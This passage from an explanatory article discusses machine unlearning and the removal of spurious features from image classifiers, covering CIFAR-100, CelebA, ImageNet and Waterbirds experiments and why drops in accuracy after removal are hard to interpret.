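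In another test, the researchers deleted CIFAR-100 images that shared a simple colour cue: fish and aquatic mammals with clearly blue borders, and trees and flowers with clearly green ones. These images made up only 4.6% of the training set. A ResNet-56 again showed mismatches between unlearned and retrained features, even where standard measures suggested success.

A theoretical example explains why erasing features may not be enough. A shortcut predicts the label in all the data. A more complex pattern predicts it in most of the data but points the wrong way, more strongly, in a small group, so the pattern's effects cancel overall. A network trained on all the data learns only the shortcut, so erasing features from it cannot reveal the complex pattern. A network retrained without the small group relies mainly on the complex pattern. If the group was 1% of the data, unlearning it with random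 labels instead of retraining leaves the shortcut about 50 times as strong as the pattern.

### When removal is cheap

Removing the same feature can reduce accuracy much more on one task than on another. In *Don't Forget Too Much*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) blanked out the mouth in CelebA photographs and fine-tuned two classifiers on the results. Accuracy hardly changed for the classifier that detected baldness, but it fell substantially for the one that detected smiling. They treat the drop as evidence that the network has forgotten the mouth, so the experiment can't separately show that removal succeeded. It does show how much the loss of accuracy depends on whether other features are enough to classify the image.

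*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) looked for features that ImageNet classifiers associate with a class although they are not part of the object. It confirmed each one with photographs from the web that contained the feature without the object, which four classifiers still assigned to the class. The paper's method, SpuFix, made classifiers depend less on these features with a negligible effect on test accuracy. The effect was probably small because the object itself is usually visible in ordinary test photographs, so a classifier that recognises it loses little without the extra cue. A classifier that relied on the cue because it had never learned the object well would lose more accuracy.

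The change in accuracy also depends on the test data. Removing the background raised accuracy on Waterbirds because the test images broke the correlation, whereas removing the earrings input lowered accuracy on CelebA because earrings and lipstick still went together. When the test photographs keep the correlation, some of the drop is expected, because the classifier no longer uses a cue that works on them. A drop is better evidence that removal has damaged something else if it occurs on photographs where the cue is absent or misleading.

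That damage is smallest when the network stores the feature separately from the content of the class, and when the images used for removal make the two easy to tell apart. Rebalancing made them easy to tell apart for birds and backgrounds, and including dogs in the sample did the same for cats. Giving the network enough data to learn a replacement also helps, as the unlabelled photographs did on CelebA. A faint pattern that belongs to the animal itself, such as a cat's whiskers, is hard to remove without much damage by any of these means, because it occurs with the class in almost every photograph and similar animals share it.
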